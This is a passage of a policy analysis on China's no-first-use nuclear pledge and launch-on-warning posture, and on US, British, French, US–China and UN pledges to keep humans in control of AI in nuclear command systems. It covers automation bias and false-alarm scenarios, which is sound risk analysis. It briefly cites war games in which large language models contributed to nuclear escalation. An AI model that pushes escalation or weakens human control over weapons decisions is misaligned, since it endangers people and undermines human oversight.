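This is a good argument against a Chinese attempt to destroy the American arsenal. It applies much less to firing a few small nuclear weapons at ships or bases during a war over Taiwan, which would need only a tiny part of China's arsenal. The Pentagon says China is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, and Cheng thinks China is considering more short-range nuclear weapons. Such weapons would suit a limited first strike, but they would also let China respond to a limited American one.

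### What China's forces show

Cheng looked for five signs that China was moving away from no first use. She found evidence of more warheads on missiles and a higher alert level. She did not find exercises that began with Chinese first use, official statements that dropped the pledge, or a growing Chinese campaign against it. Newer evidence is similar.

| Sign | Evidence from 2025–26 | What it suggests |
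|---|---|---|
| Warhead storage | Perhaps 34 of about 620 warheads deployed | Supports the pledge, but less than when China deployed none |
| Alert level | "Moderate" in peacetime, with some units practising rapid launch | Fits first use or faster retaliation |
| Silos | More than 100 loaded with missiles, according to the Pentagon | Little, because nobody has shown that the missiles carry warheads |
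| Early warning | New satellites and radars, with launch drills | Consistent with the pledge if warnings are accurate |
| Official statements | Pledge repeated in November 2025 and October 2026 | Shows continuity, but costs China little |

The storage figures come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), which stresses that they are uncertain. If they are right, China has deployed about 5% of its stockpile, compared with 48% for the United States and 41% for Russia. India may have begun to deploy about 12 of its 190 warheads on a submarine.

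Submarines weaken this sign for both countries. A missile submarine can retaliate from sea only if it carries its warheads, so a government that wants a reliable force at sea has to give up separate storage for some of its weapons, even if it has no plan to strike first.

The silos are also hard to interpret. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading of missiles in commercial satellite images, though crews could have loaded them when no satellite was taking pictures. They can match the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assuming that up to 160 are for the new silos. They also think President Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers make him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times.

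### When faster retaliation could become first use

China's most important change may be its move towards launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China says it is improving early warning and rapid response. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) notes that this falls short of confirming a launch-on-warning policy. But the Pentagon reported that China launched several long-range missiles in quick succession in December 2024, as such a policy would require.

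In a Chinese exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an incoming strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander launched on the spot instead of evacuating. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the unit may have had a conventional role. They also see little evidence that China has abandoned no first use, and note that the United States and Russia have had similar systems for decades.

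Launch on warning is compatible with the pledge as long as the warning is correct. If the warning is false, China would become the first to use nuclear weapons while believing that it was retaliating. The same could happen if sensors detected real missiles that carried conventional warheads, because radar can't show what kind of warhead a missile carries.

China's description of its policy doesn't quite fit this approach. In a report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in April 2026, China said it would launch a counterstrike if it "suffers a nuclear attack", but a government that fires on warning acts before it has suffered one. China could remove some of the doubt by saying whether it would wait for a nuclear explosion before firing.

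The danger of a mistake depends heavily on whether China uses two independent kinds of sensor. Suppose a satellite system falsely reported an attack on one day in 1,000. Used alone, it would produce a false alarm about every three years. If a radar system had the same error rate and its errors were unrelated to the satellite system's, both would give a false alarm on the same day only about once in 2,700 years.

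Experts disagree about whether China has this protection. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably doesn't. But according to Kristensen and Korda, the Pentagon says in its latest report that Chinese radars can probably confirm a satellite alert. China may therefore have the equipment but no rule that commanders must wait for both warnings. Outsiders can't see whether such a rule exists, though they can photograph the radars.

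### China's proposal and the American answer

China has tried to get other nuclear powers to join its no-first-use pledge. It drafted a treaty in 1994 and renewed the idea in July 2024. The proposal covers only the five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it leaves out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, raised no first use again at the UN on 16 October 2026. He described the policy as consistent, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026), and called for early negotiations on a mutual treaty, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

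The United States has long refused to pledge no first use of nuclear weapons. President Barack Obama considered doing so in 2016 but dropped the idea after allies, including Japan, objected. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration concluded that no first use carried an unacceptable risk because rivals could do enormous damage with non-nuclear weapons. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, writes that the United States still keeps the option of first use for extreme circumstances that threaten its vital interests or those of its allies.

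The proposal would require much more of the United States than of China. China would repeat a promise it already makes, while the United States would give up a threat that its allies rely on. Alberque, in *China and No First Use*, says the idea is less reasonable than it first sounds. Even if China were sincere, it would gain from a treaty that weakened America's alliances in Asia.

Still, a good argument for a mutual pledge is that each government might be less tempted to launch on an unclear warning in a crisis if it believed the other would not strike first. But that benefit depends on trust, which an unverifiable treaty would do little to create. Zhao finds that each side sees its own strategy as a response to the other's, and that American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it is losing a conventional war.

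In response to demands for more openness, Li told the UN that openness about intentions and policy matters most, and that China's promise not to strike first was itself the most meaningful form of transparency, Xinhua reported. This is unlikely to persuade doubters, who want evidence that the promise is true. China fairly objects that publishing details of a smaller force could help an enemy target it, but it could explain its alert rules without revealing where its warheads are.

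### What peacetime evidence can support

Outsiders could in principle discover the Soviet biological programme. It had buildings, equipment and thousands of employees, and one defector revealed much of it. No comparable hidden fact would show whether a state will keep a no-first-use pledge. A defector could reveal a war plan, but a leader might reject the plan, or might make the pledge sincerely and later break it when facing defeat. The same problem affects promises to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

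The most useful peacetime signs that a no-first-use pledge is sincere are arrangements that make sudden first use difficult. The best is storing warheads away from missiles, because preparing to fire then takes time and may be visible. It is also a credible signal because it would hamper a surprise attack more than retaliation. Exercises that begin with an enemy nuclear strike help too, though a force that practises retaliation also learns much of what it needs to strike first.

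Even storing warheads apart from missiles offers limited reassurance. A nuclear war would probably follow weeks of tension or conventional fighting, and China says it would raise its alert level under a nuclear threat. By then China might have put its warheads on its missiles, as the pledge allows, and an enemy could not judge from their peacetime storage whether China would fire first.

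## The US, British and French promises to keep humans in control of nuclear use

The United States, Britain and France have each promised that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons, however they use artificial intelligence (AI). The promise concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit the order. Outsiders can't inspect NC3, just as they can't inspect an intention not to strike first. The more basic problem is that the three governments have not explained which parts of the system the promise covers.

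### The chain from sensor to launch

A leader's decision to use nuclear weapons depends on a long series of earlier tasks. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders might have days or weeks to decide, but only minutes if they want to launch before enemy warheads land. The table groups these tasks into seven stages and gives one that AI could do at each.

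| Stage | What happens | A possible job for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars pick up heat or movement | Separate real objects from noise |
| Warning | Staff identify a missile and raise the alarm | Classify the object |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and who launched it | Compare the alarm with other intelligence |
| Planning options | Planners match weapons to targets | Draft and rank responses |
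| Decision | The president or prime minister chooses | Summarise the advice |
| Transmission | Staff send a coded order | Route messages around damaged links |
| Launch | Crews check the order and fire | Predict which parts need maintenance |

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that discussion of AI in NC3 has centred on warning, targeting and decision support, in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. These uses fall mostly in the first four stages in the table, before a leader makes a decision.

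Official statements are much less specific. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret "vast data streams" (quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a 2026 speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association). Those streams could come from warning satellites or from maintenance records. In October 2024 the previous commander had said AI would give "decision advantage" and could help integrate conventional and nuclear forces, which sounds more like help with planning.

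Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy allowed for "any use of AI in our strategic systems" but named no specific use. France's report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference discusses human control in a section on control over the weapons and the decision to use them. These statements confirm that the American command uses AI and that Britain has allowed for it, but they don't show at which stages it is or would be used.

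### What the three governments promised

In its June 2022 strategy, Britain promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" and urged other nuclear states to say the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

On 29 July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly promised in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That October, the Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for the same actions, including those needed to end nuclear use. All three governments endorsed the joint wording again at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea.

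The promise covers all actions critical to "informing" a decision on nuclear use, so it seems to cover even the radar that warns of an attack. In 2021 an American commission on AI had recommended a narrower pledge, that states affirm that only human beings can authorise nuclear use, which covers one stage of the chain. But the joint paper doesn't specify which actions are critical, or what a person must do to be in control of one.

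Under a 2012 Pentagon policy, a weapon has a human "in the loop" if a person must select the target and authorise the attack. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but doesn't have to approve each attack. A warning system doesn't attack anything, so the definition of "in the loop" doesn't specify how closely an officer must check an alarm.

President Donald Trump's administration has kept the pledge. In a report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May 2026, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both in informing the president's decisions on nuclear use and in carrying them out. By contrast, it has said little or nothing about the anti-satellite pledge.

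The new sentence leaves out "all actions critical to". Without the word "critical", the promise could cover minor actions too. But it could also be weaker, since the old text required human involvement in each critical action, while under the new one a single person somewhere in the process of informing the president might be enough. "In all cases" supports the stronger reading, though the officials who wrote it may only have wanted a shorter sentence.

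Russia, China, India and Pakistan have made similar statements, so seven of the nine nuclear-armed states now have some version of the promise. The Arms Control Association lists none from Israel or North Korea. The promise has spread much more widely among capable states than the anti-satellite pledge did, but most of the newer texts are looser. India, for example, said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The association lists Pakistan, but not Russia, China or India, as having endorsed the South Korean text, which includes the language on informing and executing.

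### A false alarm, stage by stage

Suppose that during a crisis a radar picks up a research rocket, and an AI system classifies it with 97% confidence as a missile heading for the United States. The duty officer, who has no time to go through the raw signals, confirms the warning. Another AI tool ranks an immediate launch of land-based missiles as the best response, because the attack might destroy them. The president has six minutes to decide, consults advisers who have seen the same display, and chooses that option. Staff send the order and crews launch the missiles.

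People acted at almost every stage of this disaster. The table shows how each promise would have applied if the government that made it had been in charge.

| Promise | Would the government have kept it? |
|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022: "human political control" | Yes, because an elected leader chose to launch |
| Joint paper, July 2022: "human control and involvement" in all critical actions | Doubtful, because the officer was involved in the warning but hardly controlled it |
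| US review, October 2022: human "in the loop" for all critical actions | Arguably, because a person approved the warning and chose the response |
| US report, May 2026: human "in the loop" in all cases | Probably, because people took part in both informing and executing |

The government might also have broken a less noticed promise in the 2022 joint paper, where the three countries said they would keep procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". Six minutes hardly seems sufficient. But time is short mainly because of the choice to be ready to launch before warheads land, an option American presidents had long before AI.

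The officer's mistake is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. How much this matters depends on how rare real attacks are. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day of the crisis is 1 in 10,000, and the AI system detects 99% of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over ten million such days, it would detect 990 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

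An officer who checked carefully and rejected 90% of the false alarms would leave about 1,000 of them. If that officer reported every real attack to the president, about half the alarms the president received would be real. If the officer instead usually trusted the machine and rejected only 30% of the false alarms, the share would fall to 12%, even though a human would still be in the loop.

In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system, Oko, wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, didn't believe it and reported a malfunction. His case is the one usually cited for keeping people in the decision chain, but it depends on the fact that he doubted the machine. An officer who had watched an AI system give correct answers for ten years might be much less willing to doubt it.

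A second, independent sensor would help. In the earlier example of China's satellites and radars, both gave a false alarm on the same day only once in about 2,700 years. But if a single AI system interprets both sets of data, a flaw in that system could cause false alarms in both at once. If even a tenth of the satellites' false alarms were repeated in the radar data for this reason, both would show a nonexistent attack about once every 27 years.

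The ranked list of options is harder to check than the warning, because an officer can compare an alarm with another sensor but has no second source that shows the best response to a nuclear attack. Su and colleagues point out that an AI system would have few past nuclear crises to learn from. They also cite several studies and war games in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, contributed to escalation. A president also can't easily ask about an option that the software left out.

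AI could also keep a false alarm from escalating. It might detect an object sooner, giving the president more time, or recognise a research rocket when a tired officer would not. The Generation's *Pumping the Breaks on Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* reports that in 1995 Russian warning systems mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a nuclear threat, although Russia had received notice of the launch. The notice had not reached the right people, and software that matched radar tracks against announced launches might have helped identify the rocket. A promise to keep AI out of warning systems altogether would rule out such uses.

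### What Congress has written into law

Congress has put human control of nuclear weapons into law, but in weaker terms than the executive's own promise. In 2023 members of both parties proposed a stronger law, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would have denied federal money to any autonomous weapons system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without "meaningful human control". The House bill had 20 Democratic and 5 Republican cosponsors, according to AIP's page on the act, but it never became law.

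Section 1638 of the US *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* for fiscal year 2025 says that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. It also says that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or the checks that confirm an order is genuine.

This section is labeled a "sense of Congress", a form legislators use to express an opinion, and its verb is "should". It deliberately covers only the execution of a decision, so the government in the false-alarm example would have complied with it. The advocacy group Encode, which says it helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

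The following year's act seems to have added nothing. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reviews the act's notable nuclear provisions, on missiles, bombers and new warheads, and mentions none on AI.

Interest revived in 2026 after a dispute over military AI. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, links the wave of bills that followed to unease about these changes. The order makes the legal wording more important, because if suppliers can't set their own limits, only the law and the Pentagon's internal rules would restrict how the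 military uses their models. Trump has also told the Pentagon to rewrite its main directive on autonomous weapons.

Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a ban on using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. According to her office's summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), the decision should stay "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from an earlier step, nuclear targeting. Her bill would also classify any AI use relating to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as "high-consequence" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

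On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would be a real prohibition, unlike Section 1638. But the committee left out Gillibrand's targeting ban, so AI could still rank the president's options.

The House draft relies more on the Pentagon to write its own rules, but it also covers the earlier stages. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the draft calls for guidelines on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, a description that fits the ranking tool in the example.

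A ban can easily be too broad. For example, an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) covers systems that would enable the "autonomous or semiautonomous" use of a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that a person has chosen, so the amendment, read literally, might cover an ordinary guided missile.

None of the 2026 proposals was close to becoming law by the autumn. A motion to begin Senate debate on the defence bill was withdrawn on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could still compare it only with the Senate committee's text.

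### Whether the promise costs anything

Critics say the promise is empty because no military wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The three governments came close to admitting this in their 2022 joint paper, which describes human control as "consistent with long-standing policy". General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, rejected taking humans out of the loop even for conventional weapons. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him as worrying that nobody would understand a decision made by "the WOPR", the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

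The promise is a poor signal to rivals for much the same reason. A government planning a surprise attack would want to choose the moment itself rather than leave it to a machine, so it could make the promise as easily as a government with no such plan.

Supporters reply that the promise sets a minimum level of human control before the pressure to speed up launch decisions grows. This is plausible, because a state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has a reason to shorten every step of its response. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts officers in a bunker still had to act, but Soviet planners had evidently given serious thought to how little human involvement they could accept. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind a rival could push states towards more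 automation again. With the promise in place, anyone who later proposed automatic retaliation would have to ask a president to break a public commitment.

China's behaviour suggests that some governments see drawbacks in making the promise. In June 2024 the White House said that Beijing had refused to match the American policy, five months before Xi Jinping affirmed human control in Lima. The refusal is only a hint that China saw drawbacks in the promise itself, because it may have been unwilling to follow an American initiative or to discuss its nuclear forces at all.

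The supporters' argument is weak because the pressure to use AI is greatest before the president decides. Classifying objects, comparing intelligence and drafting options involve many more people and far more data than the final decision, so commanders have most to gain from AI at those stages. Removing the president would save only a few minutes, at enormous political risk. Kimball warns that faster operations could weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. A minimum standard that applies only to the final choice would not protect oversight of those plans.

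A government that took the promise's words "all actions critical to informing" seriously would have to slow down or limit AI in its warning and planning systems. None of the three has yet said publicly what the words require.

### Making the promise easier to check

The easiest improvement would be to agree on what the words mean. According to the Arms Control Association, no shared definitions exist and the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice. Russia has objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the law doesn't define it, which is true, though Russia may be using the objection as an excuse to avoid limits.

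A list of actions would be more useful than a new general definition, which would probably produce the same arguments. A government could promise, for example, that a trained analyst will judge the original sensor data before a warning reaches the leader, that no single AI system will interpret data from both kinds of sensor, and that human planners will prepare the options. Each of these rules would have changed what happened in the false-alarm example. Su and colleagues similarly want states to spell out how human oversight applies to different nuclear functions, and to identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising.

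Governments could then publish the rules as doctrine. Rivals still couldn't verify them, but legislators could question officials about them, and a former officer who knew that a rule was being ignored could report a specific violation. France already publishes more than its allies. Its defence code sets out a system of government control that separates the people responsible for securing nuclear weapons from those who would carry out an order to use them. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, cites this as proof that a nuclear state can describe its safeguards without revealing secrets. Britain has no single such document.

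Berghofer's main proposal is regular fail-safe reviews, which examine whether the failure of a weapon, computer or person could lead to unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. The United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive reviews, and Congress required both. An independent commission did the first in 1990–92. That review led to at least one physical change, when the Navy added coded locks to the missiles on its submarines in the late 1990s.

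Congress ordered the other review in Section 1644 of the defence act for fiscal year 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The reviewers finished shortly before Trump returned to office in January 2025. By October 2025 the administration had said nothing publicly about the results or whether it would act on them.

A review by people outside the nuclear command is the most promising of these ideas, because reviewers with security clearances can examine systems that no foreign inspector will see. They could measure how often officers overrule a false warning from an AI system, which would be better evidence of human control than any declaration. The weakness is that the findings stay secret, because publishing them could show an enemy where the system is vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off. A government could still publish who carried out the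 review, what questions they asked and how many of their recommendations it had accepted.

Self-assessment is easier to arrange but less useful. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* gives governments a long list of questions about testing, backup systems and training. Some are probing, such as whether a state has measurable signs that its staff rely too heavily on AI. But one pledge it recommends would keep AI out of NC3 unless it is "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy", a condition every government would say its own systems meet.

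The Senate committee's draft would create better evidence in the United States by requiring records of how military AI systems select targets, realistic testing, and a central register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon may not be able to do the testing, however, because the administration has proposed cutting the responsible office's budget by two thirds.

The Arms Control Association has also suggested negotiating a binding declaration on human control and agreed practices for limiting the risks of AI. Without those practices, a binding text would make a vague promise harder to leave without making it easier to check. There is also no obvious place to negotiate one. The United States has proposed working groups among the five recognised nuclear powers, missile launch notifications and better crisis communication, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)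 reports that as of May these ideas had "not yet gained consensus".

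## The US–China statements and the UN vote on human control

In the summer of 2024 the White House said that China had refused to promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use. By November Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had agreed on a sentence on the subject. A year later the UN General Assembly called on every nuclear-armed state to keep humans in control, and none of those states voted in favour.

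### From refusal to agreement in 2024

Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, and officials held one round of talks in Geneva the following May. Washington wanted Beijing to adopt the American policy. According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024), Tarun Chhabra, technology director at the US National Security Council, said that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that every country should commit to this.

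In September 2024 South Korea hosted a summit on military AI in Seoul, where 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action". Its nuclear passage used the language of the 2022 American, British and French promise of human control over all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. China did not endorse the blueprint. The organisers had excluded Russia over its invasion of Ukraine.

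Two months later Biden and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, their last meeting before Donald Trump took office. Both governments reported, in matching words, that the leaders had agreed people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders had also said that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. China had never made the statement about nuclear weapons before, according to Connecticut Public's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

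It isn't clear why Xi agreed in November to something China had avoided in September. The Lima sentence is narrower than the Seoul one, which may have made it acceptable. It was also an agreement between two equals, while the Seoul text repeated a formula that Washington and its allies had written. Xi also told Biden he wanted to work with the next administration, so a friendly gesture had some value to him. The wording and the setting changed together, so it's impossible to tell from this episode which mattered more.

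### What "the decision" leaves out

The Lima sentence covers only one of the seven stages between a sensor and a launch, the decision itself. The 2022 promise also covers the critical steps before and after that decision. The government in the earlier false-alarm example would have kept to the Lima wording, because the president still made the choice to launch.

Neither government has adopted a stricter reading of the sentence, though one could argue that a president who has six minutes, and who sees only what the software has selected, doesn't control the decision in any useful sense. Both have reasons to avoid that reading. China is working towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, which makes fast sorting of radar and satellite data more valuable. US Strategic Command already describes AI as integral to its work.

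In February 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm institute SIPRI called the Lima statement an important point of convergence. She also saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The two observations are compatible because the statement restricts AI only in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

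### What Trump and Xi published in September 2026

The Trump administration kept the American promise of human control and repeated the 2022 wording with Britain and France in October 2025. The statement expressed American policy, not an understanding with China.

The subject came up again in trade talks. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each government would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency", as Lonergan recounts. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first of its kind under the two countries' economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

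After the visit, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "AI" and "in November 2026".

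The Chinese readout of the leaders' meeting also said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that "AI must be kept under human control". The White House's passage on AI covered only the dialogue and the channel. Washington had pressed for a statement on human control in 2024 and Beijing had resisted, but this time only the Chinese readout included the phrase. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

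The Chinese line is easier to satisfy than the Lima sentence, which at least names an act that a person must decide on. Under the Chinese line, a general could say that a warning system is under human control because someone can switch it off.

The dialogue is also an awkward place to discuss nuclear weapons, because Bessent and He are responsible for economic policy, not nuclear forces. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons. The United States has no equivalent office and divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. A dialogue led by the Treasury could work well for dealing with a commercial AI model that gets out of control, but it is unlikely to establish how a missile officer checks an alarm.

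### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

Chinese negotiators said that they had run short of time in September and would take up specific issues in November. That is the account in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television on what the November talks should discuss. It suggested three subjects:

- a common scale for AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control over a model
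- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one
- a wider framework that would give more countries a say

Nuclear weapons were not on the list. On 10 November Bessent added that he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

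Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's own view and reports no agreement on military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day.

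Bessent gave a different account on American television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements.

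| Statement | What people must control | Names nuclear weapons? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, July 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Yes | The United States, Britain and France together |
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Both governments, in matching words |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI in general | No | Chinese readout |
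| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI in general | No | Chinese readout |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Military decisions, and "major military actions" in particular | No | Bessent, in a television interview |

Bessent's version is the most ambitious of the US–China statements because it would cover conventional war as well as nuclear war, but it is also the least precise. He spoke of humans being "involved" in decisions that AI "makes", which would include a duty officer approving a false alarm without checking it. He did not say which actions count as major. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

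The agreement Bessent described can't yet count as a pair of reciprocal pledges, because only the US side has described it. Bessent may have accurately reported something Xi said in private, or he may have presented Xi's general remark about AI as an agreement about war. China could settle the matter by repeating Bessent's words. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

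It is unclear whether officials also held their separate November session. On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese outlet Caixin, still listed the session as due that month. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have served as that session, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, it produced no published rules for the incident channel.

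### What the General Assembly demanded

As the United States and China moved away from their 2024 wording, other countries tried to build on it. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" continue over NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. "Demands" is a stronger verb than the "calls upon" in the 2022 resolution on anti-satellite tests, but it has no more legal force.

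It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" two points: that NC3 systems using AI will remain under human control and oversight, and that they "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly asked governments to report voluntarily on how they put this into practice, as far as national security allows. It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

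These requests stem from concerns in the preamble that AI could shorten the time for a response and distort what decision-makers see. The preamble also lists the risks that AI could malfunction, be compromised by an intruder or produce false outputs that people trust too readily.

The preamble also takes note of the Lima statement and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It quotes the wider promise about informing and executing decisions, but attributes it only to France and Britain. The United States had made that promise with them in 2022 and repeated it weeks before the vote. A reader of the resolution alone would think that the United States had accepted only the narrower wording it shares with China.

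The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine states that voted against it were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

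This was a much weaker result than the 155 votes for the American anti-satellite resolution three years earlier. The totals look more like those for a resolution on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which passed the same day by 119 to 45 with 12 abstentions. Most states probably voted according to their views on nuclear disarmament, since few can have wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war.

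### Whether a "no" contradicts the promise

In their joint *Explanation of vote*, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2025) gave a single reason, that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. In the next sentence they repeated their 2022 promise.

The complaint about benefits has some basis. The resolution mentions the advantages of AI only for nuclear disarmament, such as verifying cuts, and omits AI that might recognise a harmless rocket or give a president more time to decide. But it doesn't call for keeping AI out of NC3. A government could use AI for warning under human supervision and still comply.

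Some conduct might break one text but not the other, which bears on whether the vote conflicts with the promise. If a government let software route messages around damaged links with nobody watching, it would breach the Assembly's demand for oversight of the whole NC3 system, but perhaps not the three-country promise, which covers only critical actions. If an AI system classified an alarm and sent it straight to the president while an officer watched and could have stopped it, that might count as oversight under the resolution, but it would break the three-country promise because nobody took part in a critical action.

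The promise and the resolution each include something the other lacks, so a state can reject the resolution and still keep its promise. The resolution mainly adds a request that states explain publicly how human control works in practice. The three governments have never done this for their own promise, and a yes vote would have made the omission more embarrassing. That may be why they did not vote yes, but this is a guess, since they did not cite it as a reason.

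They may also have wanted to control the wording themselves. In the same speech they reaffirmed their voluntary moratoria on producing material for nuclear weapons, so they did not object to unilateral pledges. But they denied that the nuclear ban treaty contributes "in any way" to customary international law. Governments concerned about customary law would be wary of an Assembly text that begins with the word "demands". *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly suggests that the nuclear states voted as they did to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

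The United States seems to have had a further motive for its vote on nuclear command, a wider rejection of UN rules on AI that began under Trump and that its allies did not share. It also opposed a general resolution on military AI, after voting for a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation warned against "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. Britain and France were not among the five states that voted against the general resolution.

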